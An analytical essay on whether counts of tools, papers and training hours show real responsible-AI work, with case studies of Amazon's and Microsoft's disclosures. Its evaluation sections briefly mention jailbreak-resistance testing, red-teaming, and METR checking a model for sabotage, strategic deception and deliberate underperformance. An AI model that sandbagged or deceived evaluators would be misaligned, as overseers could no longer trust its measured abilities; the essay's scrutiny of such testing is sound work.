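# Counting tools, papers and training hours as evidence of a company's responsible-AI work

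## What companies count, and two ways to read a count

Amazon reports that its responsible-AI work has produced more than 70 tools and other offerings, more than 500 papers, studies and scientific blog posts, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. Microsoft and Google have published similar tallies. A responsible-AI programme is the people, rules, reviews, tools and training a company uses to keep its AI systems from causing harm. Figures like Amazon's are output metrics, or counts of what a programme made or delivered. Outcomes are the changes the programme brought about, such as fewer harmful failures, or a release that the company delayed until engineers had fixed a fault.

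A long list of tools and papers may be evidence that a company has committed money and skilled people to responsible AI and can act on it. It may also be evidence only of activity, and perhaps of a wish to look responsible. Which reading is right depends on how outputs relate to outcomes. Charities, foundations and governments have long faced the same problem with social programmes, which they judge using a discipline called programme evaluation. It has a standard way of describing how outputs relate to outcomes.

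### From inputs to impact

Evaluators draw a programme as a chain of five links called a logic model. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* lists the links as inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Inputs are what a programme consumes, such as the resources, raw materials, staff and funding named in the Innovation Growth Lab's *Logic Model Template* (2026). Activities are the work that people do with those inputs. The Kansas Children's Cabinet's *Using a Logic Model* (2021) defines the other three links. Outputs are the volume of work a project accomplished, usually a quantity. Outcomes are benefits or changes for the participants. Impact is the long-term consequence, a fundamental change in a system or a society, intended or not.

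Suppose a company sells banks a model for screening loan applications. Its inputs are a year's salary for two engineers and a file of past loan decisions. The activity is writing and testing software that compares the model's error rates across groups of applicants. The output is one finished tool, which adds one to the company's published count, but nothing has changed yet for any borrower. For there to be an outcome, the team that owns the loan model has to run the tool, discover, for example, that the model turns down creditworthy applicants over sixty twice as often as younger ones, and retrain the model until the gap shrinks. The impact comes years later, if more older people hold loans that they can repay. The count is the same whether the loan team runs the tool before every release or never uses it.

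Papers and training hours are both outputs, though an hour of training is also close to an input because it is an hour of salary. The outcome of a paper would be a product that fails less often because a team adopted the paper's method. The outcome of training would be an employee who does something differently afterwards.

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's guide groups outputs with outcomes and impact under "intended results", so a company that lists its tools as results is using the word as evaluators do. But the foundation also describes a logic model as a picture of the theory and assumptions underlying a programme. One of those assumptions is that building a tool makes the company's systems less harmful, and counting the tools does not test it.

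### The case for counting

Companies that publish counts tend to argue that they have the capacity to do responsible-AI work. Amazon writes that its approach, together with "the necessary tools and expertise", enables it to give customers what they need for their own responsible-AI practices. Capacity does matter, because a product team cannot compare error rates across groups without software, data and somebody who knows how. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. They heard about a lack of money to replace or relabel a flawed dataset and a lack of staff time for a fairness evaluation. Some interviewees tried to make automated tools as easy to use as possible so that more product teams would adopt them. A count of zero would therefore be a bad sign, but a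 high count is much weaker evidence of good work, because a company can have the capacity for good work without doing it.

A company can also easily compile a count from its own records, publish it without exposing any product's weaknesses, and repeat it every year. If the rule for what qualifies as a tool, a safety paper or a training hour stays the same, outsiders can follow the trend and learn from changes, such as a halving of the annual figure after a round of layoffs.

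The best argument for counts, though, is that they are hard to replace. Outcomes are often confidential. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or their company's lawyers. Outcomes are also hard to attribute. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Basic Logic Model Development* gives the example of a free clinic that wants to reduce emergency care for the uninsured. If such visits fall, the clinic still has to rule out that uninsured residents left town or that local employers started offering health insurance. An AI company whose chatbot produces fewer harmful answers this year has the same problem, because the model, the users and the filters may all have changed at once.

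Staff inside companies have practical trouble with measurement. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he saw none that was concrete enough in his time there. When responsible-AI staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no clear answer. Ali and colleagues add that some staff spent time trying to measure a goal that might not be measurable, when they could have been putting useful practices in place. In a policy brief from the same research, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), they warn that government-set toolkits and numerical thresholds could backfire by oversimplifying questions that differ from one application to the next.

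All this is a good reason not to demand a single outcome score, but a weaker reason to rely only on counts of tools, papers and training hours. A company that cannot prove its tool prevented harm can still report how many launches went through the tool, how often it found a fault, and how many products changed as a result.

### Numbers under pressure

Two well-known laws describe what happens to a measure when people start to depend on it. One, by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, applies to statistics in general. He wrote that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist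 Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Strathern observed that the audits examined a university's provision for education more than the education itself. Tools, papers and training hours are likewise a company's provision for responsible AI.

Goodhart's law applies where somebody is under pressure to move the number, and it is easy to apply it too widely. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart did not oppose targets in general, and that his job would have made it hard for him to do so.

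In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law from his work on social programmes. He argued that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. Soviet factories made small nails when their target was the number of items and large nails when it was weight. A company that rewarded managers for the number of tools could likewise expect many small tools.

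Campbell also observed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting statistics, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently very little had depended on the census.

Within companies, probably little depends on a responsible-AI count. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described pressure over engagement, revenue and launch dates, and one said it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had tied a headline metric to ethics or fairness. That interviewee was asking for the pressure Goodhart described, which was sensible because people respond to metrics. The count may matter more outside the company, where customers and legislators can take it as a sign of good conduct. If so, distortion is more likely to enter through the inclusion rule, when somebody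 decides what to call a tool, than through engineers' daily work.

### Decoupling

Goodhart and Campbell explain how a useful number becomes misleading. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an activity may have had little connection with results from the start. They argued that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting this expectation brings legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures work. A no-smoking sign, for example, protects a firm from the charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Meyer and Rowan called the separation between formal structure and daily work "decoupling". Close inspection would expose it, so the organisation avoids inspection and substitutes goals that are easier to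 meet. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", they wrote, adding that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divided the idea into two gaps. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation announces something and does not do it. In a means–ends gap, the organisation does what it announced, but the link between that work and the goal is unclear. They consider the means–ends gap more common and more consequential. In the loan example, there is a policy–practice gap if the company owns the tool but the loan team never runs it. There is a means–ends gap if the team runs the tool before every release and files the report, but older applicants fare no better.

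The tool count is the same in both cases and at a company where the tool works. It might even be higher where the means–ends gap is wide. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that keep monitoring work whose effects are unclear to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. From outside, this would look like new offices, courses and procedures, so a rising count fits a decoupled programme about as well as an improving one.

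The same label can cover very different things. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three said they had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and the documents called strategic plans differed remarkably from one another.

The evidence is thinner for AI companies. Ali and colleagues found that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Responsible-AI staff often saw a product only after the model had been trained and the launch was close. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The study's 25 interviews, with people willing to talk, can show how decoupling happens but not how common it is. *Doing versus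 saying*, a broader study of large global firms, finds responsible-AI practice scattered across them.

None of this shows that companies are being deceitful. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures differed in how and why their practice departed from their policy. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes not.

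### Ethics washing, and the reply to it

Critics of technology companies are often less charitable. They use "ethics washing" to describe a company inventing or exaggerating its concern for ethics, usually to protect its reputation or hold off regulation. A related charge, "safetywashing", is that a company presents work as a safety advance when it mainly reflects general gains in capability or serves the company's image. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, extends the criticism to universities, describing a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs are the suppliers. If this description is right, a university's name on a company-funded paper is weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

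Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but objects to a backlash that reduces ethics to ethics boards and self-governance schemes and then dismisses the whole subject as a façade. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and defends moral philosophy as a way of judging competing policies.

A more practical reply, which Bietti does not make, is that companies will publish fewer figures if every published figure attracts the charge of washing. Meyer and Rowan lend this some support. They argued that evaluation lowers morale and confidence, and that organisations which depend on legitimacy respond by keeping inspection to a minimum. Their main cases were schools and hospitals, so this remains a conjecture for AI companies. The reply is also awkward for anyone who uses it to defend counts, because a company that fears criticism will keep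 publishing numbers that cannot embarrass it, such as how many tools it has built, and withhold those that can, such as how often its safeguards fail. Critics who want better disclosure have more to gain by asking for the missing figures than by mocking the published ones.

### Five questions for any count

1. What did the company include? A "tool" may be a software package, a checklist or a template, and a list of "papers" may contain blog posts.
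2. Over what period did it count? A running total since the programme began can never fall, even if the company closed the programme last year.
3. Out of what total? The total is the denominator, the number that gives a count its scale. Fifty thousand hours of training is five hours each for a staff of 10,000 and three minutes each for a staff of a million.
4. Who checked the figure? In one American schools experiment that Campbell described, contractors whose pay depended on test scores had taught pupils the answers, and it took an outside evaluator to discover it. Outsiders are no guarantee, however: Meyer and Rowan found that accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept an organisation's categories at face value.
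5. What changed because of it? *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges the same move on researchers who study corporate responsibility, from whether companies carry out such activities to how those activities affect society and the environment. New York City had outputs to report in October 2023, when it published an AI action plan with guiding principles and a new official to oversee them. By early 2024, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recounts in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, the city was under scrutiny over a chatbot that was prone to giving small-business owners misleading advice about regulations. For a company, a good answer would be a release that it delayed, or a product that it altered, because of what one of its tools had found.

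## Amazon's tally of 70 tools, 500 papers and tens of thousands of training hours

Amazon's tally dates from July 2024 or earlier. Vasi Philomin, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, gave it in Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI*, which AWS News Feed's entry of the same title (2024) dates to 10 July. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, repeated the figures on Amazon's corporate site in an appeal for global AI rules, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI* dates to 22 July. The figures were still on Amazon's responsible-AI page in September 2025 or later. They also appear in Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, an undated article that was still online in 2026.

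| Version | Tools | Papers | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AWS blog, 10 July 2024 | over 70 "offerings, tools, and mechanisms" | over 500 "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs", published or funded | tens of thousands of hours since July 2023 |
| Amazon, policy post, 22 July 2024 | more than 70 "capabilities and features" | more than 500 "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs" | tens of thousands of hours |
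| Amazon, corporate page, September 2025 or later | more than 70 "offerings, tools, and mechanisms" | more than 500 "published research papers, studies, and scientific blogs" | tens of thousands of hours |
| Amazon Science, online in 2026 | over 70 "tools" | more than 500 "research papers", funded or published | tens of thousands of hours |

"More than 70" would be accurate for 71 tools or 300, so Amazon may have kept building tools without updating its count. It did start new safety work after July 2024, including a framework for dangerous capabilities. But because the stated minimum has not changed in two years, it can't show how the number of tools has changed over that time.

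Amazon has also given two accounts of where these outputs came from. On its corporate page, it attributes them to collaboration with industry experts and academics. In the Amazon Science article, it attributes them to the process its own scientists use to build large models. Both accounts may be partly true, but readers cannot tell from them which team was responsible.

### The tools

None of the four pages lists the 70. Philomin's post describes some likely candidates: Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, an adjustable filter for customers' AI applications; a service for evaluating models; an invisible watermark for generated images, with a way to detect it; and more than ten AI Service Cards, documents on the intended uses and limits of particular AI services. If each card counts as an offering, at least ten of the 70 are documents. If Amazon counts what Zapolsky called "capabilities and features",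 a single product such as Guardrails could count several times. A "mechanism" might be a review procedure with no software.

Like Amazon, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word "tool" loosely. Its catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI includes an entry for one of Amazon's general-purpose models, *Amazon Nova Premier*, based on the company's safety tests of the model. By that standard, any model with a published safety evaluation could count as a responsible-AI tool.

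Amazon gives neither a start date for its count of 70 tools nor a total to compare it with. It would help to know how many AI products Amazon has and how many of them went through each internal tool before launch. Customers can try the external tools, but outsiders cannot see the internal ones, and Amazon does not say how many of the 70 are internal.

Philomin makes one claim about effects, writing that Guardrails helps customers block "up to 85%" of harmful content beyond what the underlying models block. That is better evidence than another tool on the list, but 85% is the best case, and the effect on the public also depends on how many customers turn the filter on and how they configure it.

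### The papers

Amazon's 2024 count of 500 covered papers, studies and "scientific blogs" that it had funded or published. Amazon Science later used the same number for research papers alone. If some of the original 500 were blog posts, the later claim is true only if enough new papers had appeared by then. They may well have, but Amazon has not published a bibliography that would show this. Of the three figures, this is the easiest for Amazon to make checkable, because research papers are usually already public.

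The tally includes papers Amazon "funded", and these could make up much of the total. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a three-year, $20 million programme on fairness in AI, funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation. It supported 70 academics at more than 40 institutions, who produced 283 publications. Amazon does not say whether those are among the 500. If they are, they make up more than half of that minimum, and public money helped to pay for them. Amazon has also funded more than 120 research projects and 65 doctoral fellowships through its university hubs since 2021, and those presumably led to papers too.

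Paying academics to study fairness is a good use of money, and they may be freer than Amazon's staff to publish unwelcome results. But their papers are weak evidence about Amazon's own systems, because the team that trains the company's models may never see them. A shorter list of methods that Amazon adopted from this research, with the products that use them, would be better evidence than a count of 500 papers. Amazon also gives no total for its AI research alongside the tally, so readers cannot tell what share the 500 papers represent.

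### The training hours

Philomin's post is the only one of the four with a period for the training: since July 2023, or about a year. The denominator is missing, and here it matters enormously. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true figure was 50,000 hours. Spread over a round 1.5 million employees, the rough scale of Amazon's whole workforce, that is

50,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,500,000 people = 2 minutes each.

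If instead 5,000 specialists took all the training, they averaged 10 hours each. "Tens of thousands" could also mean 20,000 or 90,000 hours. The average per person would then be between 48 seconds and 3.6 minutes for the whole workforce, or between 4 and 18 hours for the specialists.

An average of two minutes per employee would be an unfair description of the programme, because a warehouse worker has little use for a course on model explainability. The right denominator is the number of people whose work can make an AI system more or less harmful, which includes engineers, scientists and the managers who decide when to launch. Amazon has not published that number with the tally.

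The figures of 70 tools and 500 papers are minimums, but "tens of thousands" of training hours also implies a total below 100,000. At an illustrative rate of 50,000 hours a year, Amazon would have passed 100,000 in July 2025, yet its corporate page still used the phrase that September or later. Either staff trained for fewer hours a year than that, or nobody had updated the sentence.

The company probably has better figures. The Hiroshima report is a set of answers to a standard questionnaire for AI companies, which the OECD publishes on its website. One question is whether and how relevant staff are trained in governance policies and risk management. Amazon answered yes, and listed custom sessions with the teams that run its services, courses from its in-house Machine Learning University, practical work with scientists and other experts, and platforms that track employees' training. It gave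 no hours or completion rate, and even those wouldn't show whether the courses changed how anyone worked.

### Who checks

None of the four pages mentions an outside auditor. Ten days after Zapolsky's post, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). The group welcomed Amazon's watermarks and model documentation but argued that no trillion-dollar company should be the sole judge of whether it has met safety standards. It wanted rigorous third-party evaluations and a government able to act on the results.

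Outside tests of Amazon's models are better evidence of its responsible-AI work than an audit of the tally would be. An auditor could confirm that Amazon has 70 tools without learning whether any of them works. Amazon has published some outside tests, along with accounts of how it builds the models and decides whether to release them.

### How Amazon builds its models

Amazon Science divides responsible-AI work in model development into four phases. In pretraining, when a model learns general language from a large body of mostly public data, the team adds material on safety, security and fairness. It might turn a policy document on privacy into several exercises in which the model has to explain a concept, answer a question about compliance, and judge whether an action would break the rules. Chentao Ye, a scientist on the team, argues against filtering out everything harmful, because a model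 that never encountered a harmful idea in pretraining will not recognise it as sensitive later, which makes later safeguards less effective.

In post-training, the model produces several answers to unsafe and borderline requests. People rank the answers by how helpful they are and how well they follow Amazon's policies, and engineers use the rankings to train a second model that scores further answers. The evaluation team then collects prompts that are likely to make the model misbehave. For the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon runs automated tests first, then brings in outside experts for a review if a score is worrying.

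This adds the activities that the tally leaves out and gives some idea of where a tool would be used. Encouragingly, the evaluators also test whether the model refuses harmless requests. A team that cared only about a low harm score would have no reason to run that test, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly.

The account includes few outcomes, though. Claire O'Brien Rajkumar, who leads the policy team, gives a hypothetical example of an image generator. Her team might foresee that it would depict doctors only as white men, and so make sure that the training images came from varied sources. The plan is sensible, but the example doesn't show that the team changed a real product.

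### The rule for stopping a release

A safety framework is a company's published rules for when a model's dangerous abilities require safeguards or a halt. Amazon published its own in 2025, as part of the Paris AI summit, with three thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can

- give a non-expert enough help, beyond what public sources offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
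- enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation; or
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI models that pose severe risks.

Before a release, Amazon tests the limits of what the model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president responsible for it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon then adds safeguards and tests them, and senior leaders decide whether to release the model. Amazon has promised that if the safeguards are inadequate, it will not deploy the model until it has better ones.

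The framework has a clearer denominator than the tally because it applies to every frontier model Amazon develops. Amazon has also promised to publish information about the safety evaluation with each launch, so outsiders can notice if it is missing. However, the thresholds are high, and words such as "material" and "reliably" leave room for judgement by Amazon's own executives, who have a commercial interest in the launch. Amazon's published evaluations put Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite below every threshold, so they do not show what those executives would do with a profitable model that crossed one.

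The Hiroshima questionnaire gave Amazon a chance to describe smaller decisions. One of its questions, very close to the fifth one for any count, is how tests inform what the company does about the risks they identify. Amazon answered that its tests provide "actionable insights" for safeguards, referred readers to the framework, and gave no example. The questionnaire is useful because every participating company gets the same question, which makes a vague answer easy to spot. Amazon still wrote its own answers, whereas in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, university researchers score the company's disclosures one indicator at a time.

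### Outside tests of Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), written by Amazon employees, reports the first full evaluation of Nova Premier under the framework. The model was Amazon's most capable at the time. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of the evidence: Nemesys Insights on weapons, and METR, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluations, on automated AI research. Amazon's own security staff carried out the hands-on cyber tests.

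Nemesys selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts blind-scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety. Nova Premier refused 17 per cent of the prompts, partly deflected 18 per cent and answered the other 78 prompts directly. The experts had labelled 44 of those 78 "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

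Krishna and colleagues call this a false-negative rate of 61 per cent but do not state the base. The rate would fit if the experts had put the label on 72 prompts and the model had answered 44 of them. The base cannot be the 78 direct answers, because 44 of 78 is 56 per cent. If it was 72, Nova Premier directly answered most of the questions that experts thought it should certainly refuse.

Nemesys concluded from this limited test that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological weapons, so the framework allowed Amazon to release it. Krishna and colleagues promise more rigorous tests of future models, but they report no change to Nova Premier in response to the finding. The finding is still far more informative than anything in the tally, and Amazon deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing number.

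METR reviewed transcripts of six machine-learning engineering tasks and the logs of a simulation in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. It re-scored the engineering work by hand and found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the simulation. But Amazon had left its content filters on, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests without them to make sure the model wasn't performing below its real ability.

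Amazon's automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56 per cent of those simulated scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for Nova Pro, the previous model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more capable model behaves in more complex ways and so attracts more flags, and they report that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. This may be right, but a company would also see more flags and no crossed threshold if its newer model were less safe in ordinary ways that a threshold for catastrophe does not cover.

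Krishna and colleagues write in their introduction that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release, but the reviews they describe are narrower. METR judged one of the three thresholds, Nemesys reported an exploratory test on biology, and no outside reviewer is mentioned for the cyber tests.

Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* gives the results of two security companies' tests of how easily a user could get harmful content out of the model. PRISM Eval used software that tries increasingly sophisticated prompts until a model produces something harmful. It counted the attempts, since a more resistant model takes more of them.

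| Model | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 52 |
| Nova Premier | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 thinking | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 |

Amazon Science says above the article that Nova Premier "comes out on top" in both companies' tests. In PRISM's, it beat every rival in the comparison, most of them by a wide margin, but did worse than Amazon's own Nova Pro, as it did in the simulations.

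ActiveFence gave three models the same set of prompts, covering Amazon's eight categories of responsible AI. It flagged 12.0 per cent of responses from Nova Premier, 20.6 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Amazon Science does not report how many prompts there were. A gap between 12 and about 21 per cent could easily be chance with 100 prompts, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The categories may also have favoured Nova Premier, since Amazon develops its models against the same eight.

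Amazon's article quotes PRISM's chief executive as hoping for a long-term partnership, and Amazon published the evaluators' results. This does not make the scores wrong, but it means a reader cannot know whether Amazon would have published a bad result. The scores will also be useful only briefly, because AWS scheduled the model for retirement on 14 September 2026, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

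### A test that changed something

Amazon had a better answer to the Hiroshima question within three months. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study by Nemesys, with nearly 800 participants. It was an uplift study, which tests whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model than with other resources. Nemesys found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its safety filters and its monitoring for those topics.

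Here an outside party found a specific fault and the company changed a product because of it, even though the framework's threshold did not require the change. That is better evidence of a working responsible-AI programme than the 70 tools, 500 papers and training hours together. A second test would make the evidence stronger, because Krishna and colleagues do not report whether the model still helped people planning a radiological attack once the new filters were in place.

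METR again found the model below the threshold for automated AI research. It based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had supplied, plus information that helped it rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities. The cyber tests again had no named outside reviewer, and Krishna and colleagues describe the cyber threshold inconsistently. In one place they describe it as enabling a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, while elsewhere they follow the framework, which specifies a moderately skilled attacker. A non-expert needs more help from the model, so the non-expert wording makes the threshold harder to reach.

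Filters and monitoring protect the public only where Amazon runs the model. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model that customers can download, run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. These customers can leave out the kind of safeguard that Amazon added to Nova 2.0 Lite. The framework also lists training meant to keep a model safe when a malicious customer tries to retrain it. An outside test of that protection would be more useful for a downloadable model than a longer list of tools.

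## Microsoft's annual reports: from tool counts to review counts

Microsoft has published a report on its responsible-AI programme every year since 2024, so readers can follow its counts over time, which they cannot do with Amazon's. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) led with 30 customer tools with more than 100 features, a "responsible AI community" of over 400 people, and a training course that 99 per cent of employees had completed. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) repeated the figure of 30 tools. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives no total for tools or staff. Its most prominent figures are more than 450 reviews of what the company calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

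| Measure | Earlier reports | 2026 report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who completed the conduct course | 99% in both | 99% | Continues, though the course has changed |
| Sensitive Use cases | Over 900 since 2019, 300 of them in 2023 | Over 1,900 since 2019, more than 450 of them from July 2025 to June 2026 | Continues, with a different reporting year |
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Continues, with a different reporting year |
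| Red-team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 | Continues |
| Other training | More than 100,000 employees at AI events in 2023 | More than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers | Redefined: narrower topic, and outsiders now included |
| Tools for customers | 30 in both, with features rising from over 100 to over 155 | No total | Vanishes |
| People working on responsible AI | Over 400 at the end of 2023 | No total | Vanishes |

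In its announcement of the latest report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft argues for shared benchmarks because "we cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently". The same problem arises when one company changes its measures from year to year. For example, because Microsoft changed its reporting year, neither total includes the generative AI cases from January to June 2025.

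Some of the figures are also imprecise. The report gives the number of engineers, policymakers and customers Microsoft trained as more than 20,000, while the web page introducing it gives "nearly 20,000". The difference is trivial, but it suggests that nobody reconciled the two before publication.

### The same 30 tools

Microsoft's count of 30 responsible AI tools was easy to misread as one year's work, as Nguyen (2024) did in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*. Microsoft gave no period for the count, and the timeline in its report shows the company releasing such tools as early as 2020. A year later, Microsoft described the 30 as a total.

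That total did not change in 2024, although Microsoft released 42 new features that year. One of them rewrites a chatbot's answer when the source documents do not support it. Microsoft could plausibly have counted that feature and several others as tools and reported a total of 35 or 40. To its credit, it did not. But a total that stays the same despite 42 new features depends more on what Microsoft counts as a tool than on the work it did.

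Readers therefore lost little when Microsoft dropped the total in 2026. The company now describes its new tools one by one, and a customer can do more with those descriptions than with the number 30. The tools include a framework that turns a written policy into tests for an AI agent, and spotlighting, a defence that Microsoft moved from research into a product.

### How a Sensitive Use review works

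Microsoft set up the Sensitive Uses programme in 2017. It covers any AI system whose foreseeable use or misuse could

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first could;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could; or
- restrict people's human rights, as camera systems in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

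Employees must report such systems. They get help from a Responsible AI Champion, a colleague senior leaders picked to help apply the company's rules. The Sensitive Uses team first confirms that the system meets one of the criteria, then reviews the risks with the developers. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a panel that includes specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The developers test the product, sometimes with the help of a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail or cause harm. At the end, the reviewers issue requirements that, according to Microsoft, often go beyond the company's general rules. Products then usually go to a small group of users before a wider release.

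Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, went through this process in 2024. Red teams inside and outside the company attacked the underlying model and the finished product, with and without its safeguards. One risk was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so the developers added a check that blocks any output that sounds too different from the voices users can choose.

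Another case was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that it would mention findings the radiologist had not made. To meet their requirements, the developers left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits.

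Microsoft presents those acceptance rates as a good result, and they may be. But a tired radiologist who approves a wrong draft also raises the acceptance rate, and Microsoft warns in the same report that users of health products may rely on them too much. The developers did track errors, such as a draft that left out where in the body a finding was. However, Microsoft's account of the case does not include the error rate among accepted drafts, which would show how often radiologists approved wrong ones.

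### Why a review count is better evidence

Unlike a tool count, a review count goes up only when someone examines an actual product. Reviews are still outputs, but they are closer to outcomes than tools are, because each review gives someone outside the development team a chance to demand changes.

The Sensitive Use count also has a published inclusion rule (the three criteria) and a start date, so readers can work out figures that Microsoft did not highlight. The total rose by about 1,000 between the end of 2023 and June 2026. About 450 of those came in the last twelve months, which leaves about 550 for the preceding eighteen, or roughly 370 a year. The annual rate therefore rose from 300 in 2023 to about 370, then to more than 450. These numbers are rough because Microsoft rounds its totals down.

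Generative AI cases nearly doubled from one reporting year to the next, which could mean that Microsoft reviews a larger share of its products or that it launches more of them. Microsoft doesn't report the number of generative AI releases in the same period, which readers would need to interpret the growth. If it reviewed all of them, it could say so, and that would be more informative than the count.

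In 2025, Microsoft reported that its 67 red-teaming operations in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its family of small models. The 2026 figure is higher, at more than 100 operations, but Microsoft did not make a similar statement about their coverage, so the figure is arguably less informative.

The depth of a review matters as well. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day. Microsoft says that employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and that the answers automatically determine which requirements apply. This sensibly saves experts' time for difficult cases, and Microsoft has added quality checks. But it probably means that some reviews were far lighter than the one for Copilot Voice. Readers cannot tell how many without a headcount or an average time per case.

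### How many products did the reviews stop or change?

Microsoft's 2026 report breaks down the 450 Sensitive Use cases by technology and by customer. More than 30 per cent involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those custom systems were in healthcare and life sciences. The report does not give the number of cases that reviewers refused, delayed or changed.

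Microsoft has rules that should lead it to refuse some deployments. Its new requirements for using other companies' AI applications forbid deployment in certain restricted categories, and the team behind a customer-service agent on its website halts a deployment if results on automated safety and accuracy tests fall below a set standard. These rules are evidence that Microsoft is prepared to stop a deployment, but not that it has ever stopped one.

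Microsoft describes the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases as "submitted" in one place and as reviews it conducted in others, which makes the figure harder to interpret. If a team submitted a product and dropped it after hearing the reviewers' objections, that would show the process working. The product would count as a submission, but it might never become a completed review or a release.

Rigorous reviews could still produce few refusals. Teams consult the Sensitive Uses experts early in development, partly so that they can fix a bad design before anyone has to reject it, and employees who know the rules may never propose the worst ideas. The number of requirements that reviewers imposed would therefore be more useful than the number of refusals, especially alongside how many the developers had met by launch and how many an executive had waived. Microsoft must already have much of this data,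 since it built a dashboard in 2024 to track whether teams complete their responsible-AI requirements.

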